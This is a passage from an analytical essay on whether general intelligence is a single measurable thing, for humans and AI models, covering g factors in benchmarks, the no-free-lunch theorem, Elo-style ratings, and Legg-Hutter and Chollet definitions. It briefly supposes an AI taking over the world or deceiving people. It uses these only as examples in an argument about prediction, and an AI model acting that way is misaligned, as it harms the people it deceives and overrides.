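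√(pⱼpₖ) = √pⱼ × √pₖ

This expected correlation is a product of one number for each test, as in Spearman's model, with √pⱼ in place of λⱼ. Two tests that each use half the elements have an expected correlation of 0.5. No one could tell from the correlations alone whether they came from a mind like Spearman's model or one like Thomson's.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another alternative in 2006, called mutualism. A child's abilities start out unrelated but help each other to grow. Reading builds vocabulary, for instance, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow a maths lesson. In their model each ability xᵢ eventually settles at

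xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Even if the Ks are unrelated, positive Ms make the final abilities correlate. A factor analysis of the children's scores would find g, although nothing in any child corresponds to it.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls the statistical pattern "psychometric g" and the supposed single cause "psychological g". The pattern is very stable, since estimates of g from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. But this stability doesn't favour Spearman over Thomson, because any two broad enough sets of tests would also agree if Thomson were right.

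Yudkowsky warns against using g to settle what separates people from chimpanzees. He points out that someone who wanted to build the first aeroplane would ask how birds stay in the air at all, and would learn little from a score that measured which pigeons fly better than others. Similarly, g measures differences among people, but whatever lets humans learn physics may be present in every healthy person to much the same degree, in which case g would hardly register it. So a critic who shows that g has no single cause hasn't shown that nothing in particular separates humans from apes.

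### One number for an AI model

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of problems with a fixed way of scoring) as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 language models and 12 tests, and found that one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70 per cent. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found 79 per cent for 96 combinations of model and settings that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, using a public leaderboard from July 2026. Krakauer found 90 per cent, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

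These figures are much higher than the 40 to 50 per cent found in people, but they don't show that models have more general intelligence. If psychologists tested everybody from toddlers to professors, vocabulary would correlate very strongly with arithmetic, and even with shoe size, because all three increase with age. AI models differ in the same way, since recent ones are much better than early ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu made a similar adjustment, using a slightly different measure, and saw a fall from about 75 to 60 per cent, but with so few models the true fall could be zero. As Zhu notes, newer models really are better, so the adjustment also removes some real progress.

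The choice of benchmarks also matters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* warns that many of them measure the same thing, which would produce a large first factor whatever models were like in other respects. The leaderboard Zhu used covers academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and some kinds of office work, so it can't show whether models that are good at chemistry are also good at folding shirts.

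One reason the scores rise together is that developers who spend more on computing power and training text usually improve a model at many tasks at once. A school with a bigger budget can likewise improve both its orchestra and its football team, but that doesn't make playing the violin and playing football one ability.

Model capabilities also show signs of having more than one dimension. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which accounted for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variation in scores. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on each of four benchmarks of economically useful work from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Three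 factors raised this to 81 per cent under the statistical methods that fitted best, although the average did better under other methods. So the extra dimensions seem to exist, but a simple average predicts most of the variation without them.

Krakauer makes the bolder claim that the general factor has been breaking up since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. In his data its share falls from 92 to 64 per cent, but the second figure rests on four models. He also reports that once he removes the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialisation. But when five benchmarks contribute about equally to a factor, as his do, what is left after removing it must sum to roughly zero, so the average correlation will be about −1/4 whether or not the models are specialising. His better evidence is that scores on particular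 pairs of benchmarks, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, still rise and fall together.

The best-known single score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from 41 benchmarks, and it can compare models that never took the same tests, as examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers if enough other pupils sat both. The method gives each model m a capability Cₘ and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, and predicts the model's score as

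σ(α_b(Cₘ − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If one model has a higher C than another, the formula predicts that it will do better on every benchmark, and the index has to treat any exception as an error in the prediction.

The index therefore assumes a single scale and can't be evidence for one, since the method would produce a value of C for each model even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. How well the formula fits can be evidence, however. When Epoch analyzed benchmark scores, it found general capability and a second dimension, which it called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

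### No learner is best at everything

Some critics argue on mathematical grounds that no learner could be general. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and extended to optimisation with William Macready the following year. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and finitely many labels, and the truth could be any function that assigns a label to each input. A learner sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the rest. Averaged over all the functions, with each counting equally, every learning algorithm has the same error rate on inputs it hasn't seen:

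average error = 1 − 1/(number of labels)

Averaged over every possible way of assigning two labels, every algorithm is wrong half the time on cases it hasn't seen. For example, a spam filter might have seen the correct labels for three emails and have to classify a fourth. For every function that labels the fourth email spam, there is another that agrees on the first three and labels the fourth genuine. Whatever the filter guesses, it is right for exactly half of these functions. A filter that guessed the opposite of what past emails suggest would do just as well.

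*The Relativity of AGI*, which objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence", concludes from this theorem that a system can be a general learner only relative to the tasks it faces. That is correct, but the theorem averages over all possible problems, and almost all of those have no pattern to learn. In most of them, unlike in the real world, an email promising lottery winnings is no more likely to be spam than any other email. Under the theorem, one learner can still beat another on every problem anyone has ever cared about, provided it does worse on enough of the patternless ones. General intelligence is a capacity to learn in many domains, not in all conceivable ones, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

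*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, also uses the theorem, and cites Magnus Carlsen to support its claim that humans aren't general. It argues that Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary computer programs, and that people overlook this because they compare him with other people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and said that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with him. The paper replies that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

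Both sides have a valid point, but neither point settles whether people have a broad capacity to learn. A tiny fraction of all possible problems can still include medicine, plumbing and algebra. The paper proposes replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Such a system would plainly have general intelligence. The paper's more substantial claim is that specialists will outperform generalists when resources are limited, so the best machine for predicting protein structures won't also do laundry. The paper acknowledges that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share some structure and hurt when they compete. Which happens more often depends on the tasks and can't be determined from the theorem.

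*The Relativity of AGI* defines AGI relative to a family of tasks and a probability for each one. It proves that the same system can count as AGI under one set of probabilities and not under another. The proof picks one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, then puts all the probability on each in turn. The paper also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the probabilities can stop a system from counting as AGI, but its proof needs a larger change. If the definition lets a system fail 5 per cent of the time, the proof has to move more than 5 per cent of the probability to a task that the system fails.

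Even so, some comparisons don't depend on the probabilities. If one system does at least as well as another on every task in the family, its average score is at least as high however anyone weights the tasks. Similarly, a surgeon who is better than a trainee at every operation is the better surgeon whatever mix of patients a hospital admits.

### Strange machines and strong people

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think comparisons this clear will be rare between people and machines. They describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. To measure that ability with a single number, someone would have to list the kinds of goal and environment and decide how much each matters. They suggest that one reasonable method might give a system 3.56 and another, equally reasonable, a very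 different score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with a mixture of brilliance and incompetence that no human has. Today's models have read far more than any person could, yet they can misread ordinary visual scenes that people understand at a glance. Leading models also struggle with some benchmarks that people find trivial, so problems ranked by difficulty for humans would be in a different order for machines. The particular failures change quickly as developers release new models. But if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score can settle whether a machine has general intelligence. IQ tests are useful for people because someone who has the skills they measure tends to have other skills too, which may not be true of a machine.

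Scott Alexander replied to a similar objection in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) by comparing intelligence with physical strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means that Tyson would win at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and gripping things. People sum up these abilities in one word because they usually go together, and doing so doesn't assume a mysterious essence of strength. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger if one punches harder and the other lifts more. Alexander thinks people should give up the word "strength" if arm strength turns out to have nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights.

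He then argues that intelligence passes the same test. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between grip strength in people's left and right hands. Nobody needs to find a single cause in either case. People differ in strength because of age, health, hormones, exercise and other factors, each of which affects many muscles at once.

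The comparison shows that a word can be worth using even if it doesn't name a single cause. It works less well when the things compared are built differently. Lifting and gripping go together in people, but that is no reason to expect them to go together in a forklift, which can lift more than Tyson but can't open a jar. Alexander points out that GPT-4 beat GPT-2 on both parts of the SAT, and the factor studies have since found a similar pattern across hundreds of models. But those studies compare models with other models, so they provide little evidence about whether a model that beats people at mathematics will also beat them at something very different. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest on this question.

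They accept, however, that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure, so they don't object to every comparison. *general intelligence is not that definite*, a set of philosophical notes, takes a similar position, arguing that thinking is an open-ended collection of techniques, including language, mathematical concepts and the scientific method, with no principled point at which a mind becomes "general". It still argues that people should pay close attention to the creation of any machine smarter than humanity. In a footnote the author admits some discomfort, because being good at one thing does seem to go with being good at others, and the notes' view of thinking doesn't readily explain why.

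### Which claims need a single thing?

Some claims about AI depend on general intelligence being one thing. Anyone who predicts that a single discovery will suddenly make machines good at everything assumes that the lack of one part is holding everything else back. An engineer who hopes to find the part of a model responsible for its general intelligence, and turn it down without harming the model's useful skills, assumes that such a part exists. If Thomson's picture is closer to the truth, no such part exists, and a Lewis-style definition of general intelligence as whatever lets humans but not chimpanzees learn physics will have to refer to a combination of things.

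Other claims need only correlated abilities. A forecaster who expects next year's best model to be better than this year's at both law and programming can rely on the benchmark correlations, whatever causes them. A company can likewise guess how well a model will do a new kind of office work from its scores on similar work, though the guess becomes less reliable the more the new task differs from the old ones. Someone who argues that a machine better than people at science would also be better at deceiving them needs evidence that those two abilities are correlated in machines, and a high correlation between chemistry and coding scores isn't enough.

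The definition of superintelligence compares a machine with the best humans one domain at a time, so the idea doesn't require intelligence to have a single cause or a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think engineers are much less likely to build a superintelligence than a machine that beats people at only some things. Their prediction may be right, but it doesn't show that the idea of superintelligence is meaningless.

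The example claim about a machine better at AI research than the best human researchers assumes even less about general intelligence. It concerns one occupation, and it could be true of a machine that was bad at poetry and couldn't recognise a teapot. But a machine could have only some of a researcher's skills. If it wrote code a hundred times faster than any human but people still had to choose every experiment, research would often be held up while they chose. Such a machine might already speed up research, but it would not yet be better at it than the best human researchers.

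## Does calling a system intelligent predict anything about what it will do?

Even if "intelligence" refers to something real, people might learn nothing about what a machine will do from hearing that it is intelligent. Alexander Kruel made this complaint around 2012 in *The Futility of Intelligence*, a LessWrong post that copies the argument of Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) almost sentence by sentence, with "intelligence" in place of "emergence". Yudkowsky had criticised people who call intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" and think they have explained it. He didn't mind anyone saying that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, because physicists have a detailed theory of how it does. He objected to "emergence" as a complete answer, since someone who accepts it can't predict anything they couldn't predict before.

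Kruel suggested deleting the word "intelligence" from a prediction to see what is lost. If someone predicts that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world, the prediction seems to claim just as much without the words "use its superhuman intelligence to". He also suggested replacing "intelligence" with "magic". The statement that superhuman magic could use the internet to get control of robot arms sounds ridiculous, but Kruel thought a reader would learn exactly as much from it as from the same statement about intelligence.

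Molière made fun of explanations like this in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). When examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep, he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep, and they applaud him. Yudkowsky's example in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* is élan vital, the force that vitalists believed made living matter move. He calls it a "curiosity-stopper" because it gave people an answer without adding to what they knew.

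### Why the cheetah won

Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, replied to Kruel in the comments with the sentence "The cheetah will win the race, because it is very fast." This doesn't mention the cheetah's muscles or metabolism, but it rules out other reasons for winning, such as a head start or rivals who weren't trying. Similarly, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, greater numbers or better weapons as the reason. Alexander added that an explanation needn't go down to the lowest level. A historian can explain the First World War without describing the electrons in the assassin's brain.

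Nor does "fast" just restate the win, because anyone with a stopwatch can measure the cheetah's speed on an empty plain before the race.

Even the answer about opium has some content. A patient who sleeps soundly after taking opium may have been exhausted, or may have slept because he expected the medicine to work. Someone who credits the opium rejects both explanations, and a doctor can check by giving other patients a sugar pill that looks the same. The answer is funny because the examiners already know that opium causes sleep and want to know how.

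Speed, fragility and the power to cause sleep are all dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. To call a glass fragile is roughly to say that it would break if someone struck it, which can be true even if nobody ever does. This is only roughly right because a fragile glass packed in fluff can survive a blow. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's fragility. Boredom can similarly mask intelligence when a clever pupil fails an easy exam. But if a teacher blames boredom for every bad result, calling the pupil clever no longer predicts how the pupil will perform.

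How much people learn from hearing about a disposition depends on what they thought possible before. "The window broke because it was fragile" is useful to a householder who suspected a burglar, since she can stop worrying about a break-in and check whether her other windows are fragile too. Another commenter on Kruel's post compared intelligence to iron ore before modern chemistry, when people knew ore as a kind of rock that yielded iron when processed in a certain way. Calling a rock "ore" didn't explain why it yielded iron, but the word could still help a smelter decide which rocks to buy.

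Kruel's substitution does change what people should expect, because "magic" doesn't rule out any outcome. In draughts, for example, programmers have proved that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A person who followed their solution could therefore draw with any machine, however intelligent, as a commenter pointed out, but nobody can say what would happen against a magician.

Someone else noticed that Kruel's deletion test works only because the original sentence already says how the AI will take over. Suppose instead the prediction is that an AI will use its intelligence to take over the world in a way nobody can foresee. Most unforeseeable actions don't lead to world domination, so anyone who predicts this must assume the AI has some ability to find the few that do.

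### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky thinks we make predictions like this all the time. A weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov at his peak couldn't reliably predict his next move, since anyone who could always do so would play as well as he did. But they could confidently predict that Kasparov would beat an ordinary grandmaster. That prediction allows a vast number of final positions but also rules out a vast number. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport can know that the car will end up there without knowing the city or any of the turns.

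This kind of prediction is ordinary, and it also works for things that aren't intelligent. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. A pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom by a path that nobody can calculate in advance. The driver differs from the pinball when something gets in the way. A wall around the hole would stop the ball, but if the police closed the main road, the driver would take another.

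We also need to know what the player wants. If Kasparov were trying to lose to a young nephew without the boy noticing, his skill would be a reason to expect him to lose. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another web page accompanying their book. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and work towards opposite results. But two minds that are both very good at predicting the world will tend to agree if they start with the same information, because there is only one world to predict. So we can expect a very intelligent machine's predictions to be accurate whatever its goals are, but we can't tell what it will bring about without some idea of those goals.

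*The Futility of Emergence* has had its own critics, and *Emergence Spirals* (2025) tries to rescue "emergence" by proposing ways to measure it. Chess players already have a measure of skill. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which a player whose rating is d points higher than her opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player rated 400 points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. She could average 0.91 over a hundred games by winning 91 and losing 9, or by winning 82 and drawing 18.

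People can use chess ratings to predict games between players who have never met, so ratings are more than another dormitive virtue, even though they come entirely from past results. Suppose Anna's rating is 200 points higher than Ben's, and Ben's is 200 points higher than Clara's. The formula gives Anna an expected score of 0.76 against Ben, Ben the same against Clara, and Anna 0.91 against Clara. These predictions could be wrong. If the three were playing rock, paper, scissors and each always made the same choice, Anna could beat Ben, Ben could beat Clara, and Clara could beat Anna every time. No set of ratings would fit those results. Ratings work in chess because chess players rarely beat each other in circles like that.

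Yudkowsky has also proposed a measure that isn't limited to games. It starts from a list of possible outcomes, ranked by how much the system prefers them. The next step is to work out what share of them the system would like at least as much as the one it achieved:

optimisation in bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

Ten coins can land in 1,024 ways, and only one of those is all heads. Someone who wants all heads and turns the coins over to get it has achieved 10 bits of optimisation. Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If a system reliably achieves 10 bits at some kind of task, an observer can predict that its next result will be among the best 1 in 1,024 possible results without knowing which one.

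The score doesn't reflect how hard the task was. A toddler can turn ten coins heads up, and a mathematician might need a week to find the one correct answer among 1,024, but both results score ten bits. The score also depends on how people list the outcomes. If they count only the number of heads, there are eleven possibilities, from 0 to 10, and getting ten heads scores only about 3.5 bits. So a score in bits means little until people have agreed on the list, and a score calculated after the event only redescribes what happened.

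### Four battles in a row

A commenter on Kruel's post imagined a general who wins four seemingly even battles in a row and announces that he must be a genius. One in sixteen ordinary generals would win all four by luck. Alexander answered that, if skill and luck had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the general was skilled was now 93 per cent. He seems to have subtracted 1/16 from 1, which gives a slightly wrong answer.

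If a skilled general always wins, four wins are sixteen times as likely for him as for an ordinary one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says to multiply the odds by that ratio:

odds of skill afterwards = odds of skill beforehand × 16

Even odds become 16:1, a probability of about 94 per cent. But there is no reason to start with even odds. If only one general in a hundred has this kind of skill, the odds go from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of about 14 per cent, so a general who has won all four battles is still probably just lucky. He would need ten wins in a row for the probability of skill to pass 90 per cent. And if skilled generals win only three even battles in four, his four wins raise the probability to only about 5 per cent.

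The commenter compared this with how investment companies sell funds. They start several, quietly close the ones that do badly and advertise the survivors, whose managers then look brilliant.

If the general's wins are the only evidence of his genius, his genius doesn't explain them any better than the dormitive virtue explains sleep. Alexander suggested looking for other evidence, such as what other generals thought of his tactics, how he did at West Point and in war games, and whether he won by luck, for example because a meteorite hit the enemy's headquarters. Skill at chess might also hint at whether he was clever more generally or only good at war. Another commenter recommended recording predictions in advance and comparing them with what happened. In *Fake Causality*, Yudkowsky similarly warns that a theory has to predict "for tomorrow, not yesterday", because people easily persuade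 themselves that it "predicts" facts they already know.

If an AI model solves a famous problem, it may have worked out the answer or seen the solution in its training data. Testers can find out more by giving it unpublished problems.

### Is there a rating for the real world?

In *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, Kruel granted that "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but said that nobody could use such a vague concept to estimate how likely an AI was to have an advantage, or how big it would be. He compared the concept to "tech" in *Star Trek*. According to Ron Moore, a former writer on the show, the writers put the word "tech" in the script whenever a plot needed resolving and left consultants to fill in the jargon later. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* similarly complains that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a "cornucopia"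 that can produce any amount of novelty.

One reader replied that a useless answer can still be meaningful. "Your keys exist" doesn't help someone looking for them, but "your keys do not exist" would be important news, because it would mean something had destroyed them. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Kruel's question about the size of the advantage.

No one has established anything like an Elo rating for the real world. Chess players follow fixed rules, agree on who won and play enough games against each other for their ratings to settle. Nobody fights hundreds of wars from equal starting positions, and people often succeed in business or politics because of money or friends. The chess program Stockfish can beat any human at chess, but it can't stop someone from unplugging it. Epoch's index of AI capabilities uses a curve much like Elo's, but it predicts benchmark scores. Nobody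 knows how large a lead on the index a machine would need to run a company better than its present managers.

Alexander argued that we don't need a scale to compare intelligence when the difference is large enough. A dog would be a terrible general, even if someone tried to teach it strategy, and it would be just as bad at chess, mathematics and politics. He expected that whatever makes humans better than dogs at all of these would give a much more intelligent machine similar advantages over humans.

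The commenter who invented the general thought this might be wrong, because much of life might be like draughts, with a perfect strategy that isn't especially complicated. If people already play fairly close to it, extra intelligence won't help much. Kruel added that the outcome of a battle depends heavily on raw power and luck. The comparison with dogs gives a reason to expect that a much more intelligent machine would have some advantage, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be, because it provides no evidence about abilities above the human level.

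The advantage may not depend on a single quantity either. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives a hypothetical example with three separate kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. A machine that scored 0, 42 and 98 respectively might be brilliant at physics but easy to trick. Predicting how powerful it would be requires knowing how the three combine, and it is still uncertain how strongly abilities correlate in machines.

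Barack and Jaegle go further. They argue that intelligence can't be compared on a single scale, because an agent's abilities depend on its tasks and surroundings. They imagine Fred, a Stone Age master who has spent years learning to make hand axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes much better tools with much less effort, but he would be hopeless in Fred's world. In their view, intelligence belongs to the person and the surroundings together, and AGI "in the strict sense" is impossible.

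Systems can still be compared once someone specifies the tasks and surroundings, which is enough for many arguments about AI. George's factory could put Fred out of business even if nobody could say which of them was more intelligent. People who worry about advanced AI are usually thinking of machines in something like the present world, with its laboratories, computers and armies.

One claim about advanced AI is that a machine better at AI research than the best human researchers would speed up the improvement of AI. Testing this claim requires measuring ability in only one occupation. Engineers could give the machine and some leading researchers the same unsolved problems, equipment and deadline, and ask judges to compare the results without knowing who produced them. If the machine kept winning, the engineers would have evidence of its ability before it had sped up the improvement of AI,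 so the claim would be a prediction that could turn out to be false.

But the contest wouldn't be enough to answer Kruel's question about size. If every important experiment takes a month on all of a company's chips, a machine that chooses better experiments may learn more from each one, but it can't run them any faster. Nobody could tell from its lead over the human researchers whether AI would improve ten times as fast or only ten per cent faster.

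## How can intelligence be defined before there is a theory of it?

In a 2013 post for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser argued that people often do useful work on a thing before they define it exactly. He was answering researchers such as Hayes and Uther, who had objected to the term "human-level intelligence", and he took his examples from mathematics. Mathematicians used numbers for thousands of years before axiomatic set theory made the modern definition possible in the twentieth century. They also calculated with the square root of minus one, because it saved effort and gave correct results, for about two hundred years before they worked out what it meant.

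Muehlhauser also uses the example of the self-driving car. Engineers never settled whether the term covered a car that followed a buried cable, or the Navlab car that crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself for 98.2 per cent of the trip. They improved the cars anyway, because they could measure accident rates and how long a car ran without help. AI researchers have similar measures, but Muehlhauser admits that they find it hard to tell how much progress on any one of them brings general intelligence closer. Chemists did careful work with the term "phlogiston", a substance that turned out not to exist, so useful early work doesn't guarantee that an exact definition will follow.

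Muehlhauser thought a term that carried no information was useless, so he offered a rough definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had compared many existing definitions and summarized them as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Muehlhauser added that an agent who gets the same results with fewer resources seems more intelligent. MIRI adopted Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" as its working definition. Optimisation here means the power to bring about outcomes the agent prefers, and efficiency is that power divided by the resources the agent uses.

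Dividing optimisation by resources gives strange results if taken literally. A device that achieved 10 bits of optimisation on one watt would count as more intelligent than a person who achieved 100 bits on the brain's 20 watts. Legg and Hutter leave resources out for a similar reason. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

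### What a provisional definition has to do

Rudolf Carnap, the positivist who rejected the "levitational force", later described how to choose between definitions like these. In 1950 he used the word "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating many general laws), and as simple as the other requirements allow. For example, people once counted whales as fish because whales live in the sea. Zoologists departed from everyday usage by excluding whales, but this gave them a group of animals about which they could say much more. Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory for some purpose, but not true or false.

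Pei Wang, one of the researchers Kruel interviewed, used Carnap's standards to define AI. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) quotes the resulting definition, that intelligence is a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Xu's own definition is slightly looser and requires only that resources are limited. Xu concludes from it that a program that solves hard problems by trying every possibility isn't intelligent, because it doesn't learn. Xu also concludes that an ordinary machine-learning system is intelligent only while engineers are training it.

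Carnap's standards don't rule this out, since zoologists also surprised people by saying that whales aren't fish. But whether a definition is fruitful depends on the question. Someone studying how minds learn may find Wang's definition very useful. Someone who wants to know whether a machine will take over AI research learns little from the fact that, by Wang's definition, it stopped being intelligent when its training ended. MIRI's definition suits the second question better because it concerns results, but Muehlhauser concedes that it is still imprecise.

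### A score across all environments

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition into an equation. An agent and an environment take turns, with the agent acting and the environment returning an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. The agent's value V in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, and Legg and Hutter include only environments in which that total can't exceed 1.

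There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight. They measure the complexity K of an environment by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense, because a short program can print it, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no short program. Each extra bit halves the weight:

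Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that meets the limit on reward. The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

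Suppose there were only three environments, with K = 1, 2 and 3, and so weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A generalist collects 0.6 in each, while a specialist collects 1 in the first and nothing in the others.

generalist: 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.525

specialist: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The generalist scores slightly higher. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more strictly on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. On another reference machine, the same three environments might have K = 1, 4 and 4.

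generalist: 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.375

specialist: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Now the specialist is more intelligent, though neither agent has changed and neither have the environments.

Switching machines provably never changes K by more than a fixed number of bits, because one machine can always run a translator for the other. But the weights can still change a lot, since each bit doubles or halves a weight. In the example, no length changed by more than two bits. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could reorder agents, but they expected it to matter little for very capable agents and simple reference machines.

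Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, even "do nothing", some choice of reference machine gives that rule a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For "do nothing", the machine puts nearly all the weight on one environment, where the agent loses all future reward as soon as it does something. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score almost zero on another.

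Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One suggestion is to allow only machines that translate easily to and from a trusted one, but someone still has to choose the trusted one. So a definition that looks exact contains an arbitrary choice. As with the surgeon and the trainee, the choice doesn't matter if one agent does at least as well as the other everywhere.

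Other papers also criticize the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score, and suggest that a person might not do much better than some learning programs. A definition that might rank people so low differs from the everyday concept of intelligence.

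Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a sequence as random if it has no pattern that would let a program compress it, even though nobody can check for every pattern. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could have built a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical way to estimate the score by running an agent on a sample of randomly generated programs.

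### Skill and the speed of learning it

Suppose a Norwegian and a Korean both start Danish lessons and speak it equally well after a year. The Korean has probably learned more efficiently, because Norwegian is so close to Danish that the Norwegian knew much of it already. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a definition on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out its averages and weights, his formula has the shape

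generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system started with, experience is what it has encountered since, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond both. Chollet excludes skill itself because engineers can make a system excellent at almost any chosen task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, and that system can still fail when the task changes.

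He measures all three quantities by program length, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to this one kind of efficiency, though it accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence.

Chollet's definition is probably better than a measure of skill at predicting how a system will cope with something new, but it is worse at predicting what the system can already do. A machine that needed to read a million times as much as a human chemist might still become a better chemist. The example claim is about a machine's skill at AI research, however inefficiently the machine acquired it. But AI research keeps producing unfamiliar problems, so a machine that learned slowly might not stay ahead for long.

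### Four tests

Others have tried to define AGI by what a machine would have to do. Muehlhauser's companion post for MIRI describes four such tests, in what he took to be increasing order of difficulty. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine converses with judges who try to tell it from a human. Muehlhauser used the expected rules for the top Loebner Prize, under which a program would have to fool half the judges during a 30-minute conversation that included sound and pictures. In the coffee test, inspired by a remark of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to go into an ordinary American house and make a cup of coffee, finding the machine, the coffee and everything else it needs. Ben Goertzel's test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as human students do, and get a degree. In Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines have to be able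 to do the jobs people do for a living.

Each test is fairly simple and far more exact than "the capacity to learn and solve problems across many domains", but it resembles the everyday concept of intelligence less closely. Legg and Hutter point out that a machine in a Turing test may have to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic, which has more to do with being human than with being intelligent. People can fail too. One judge mistook a human for a machine, explaining that no person would know that much about Shakespeare.

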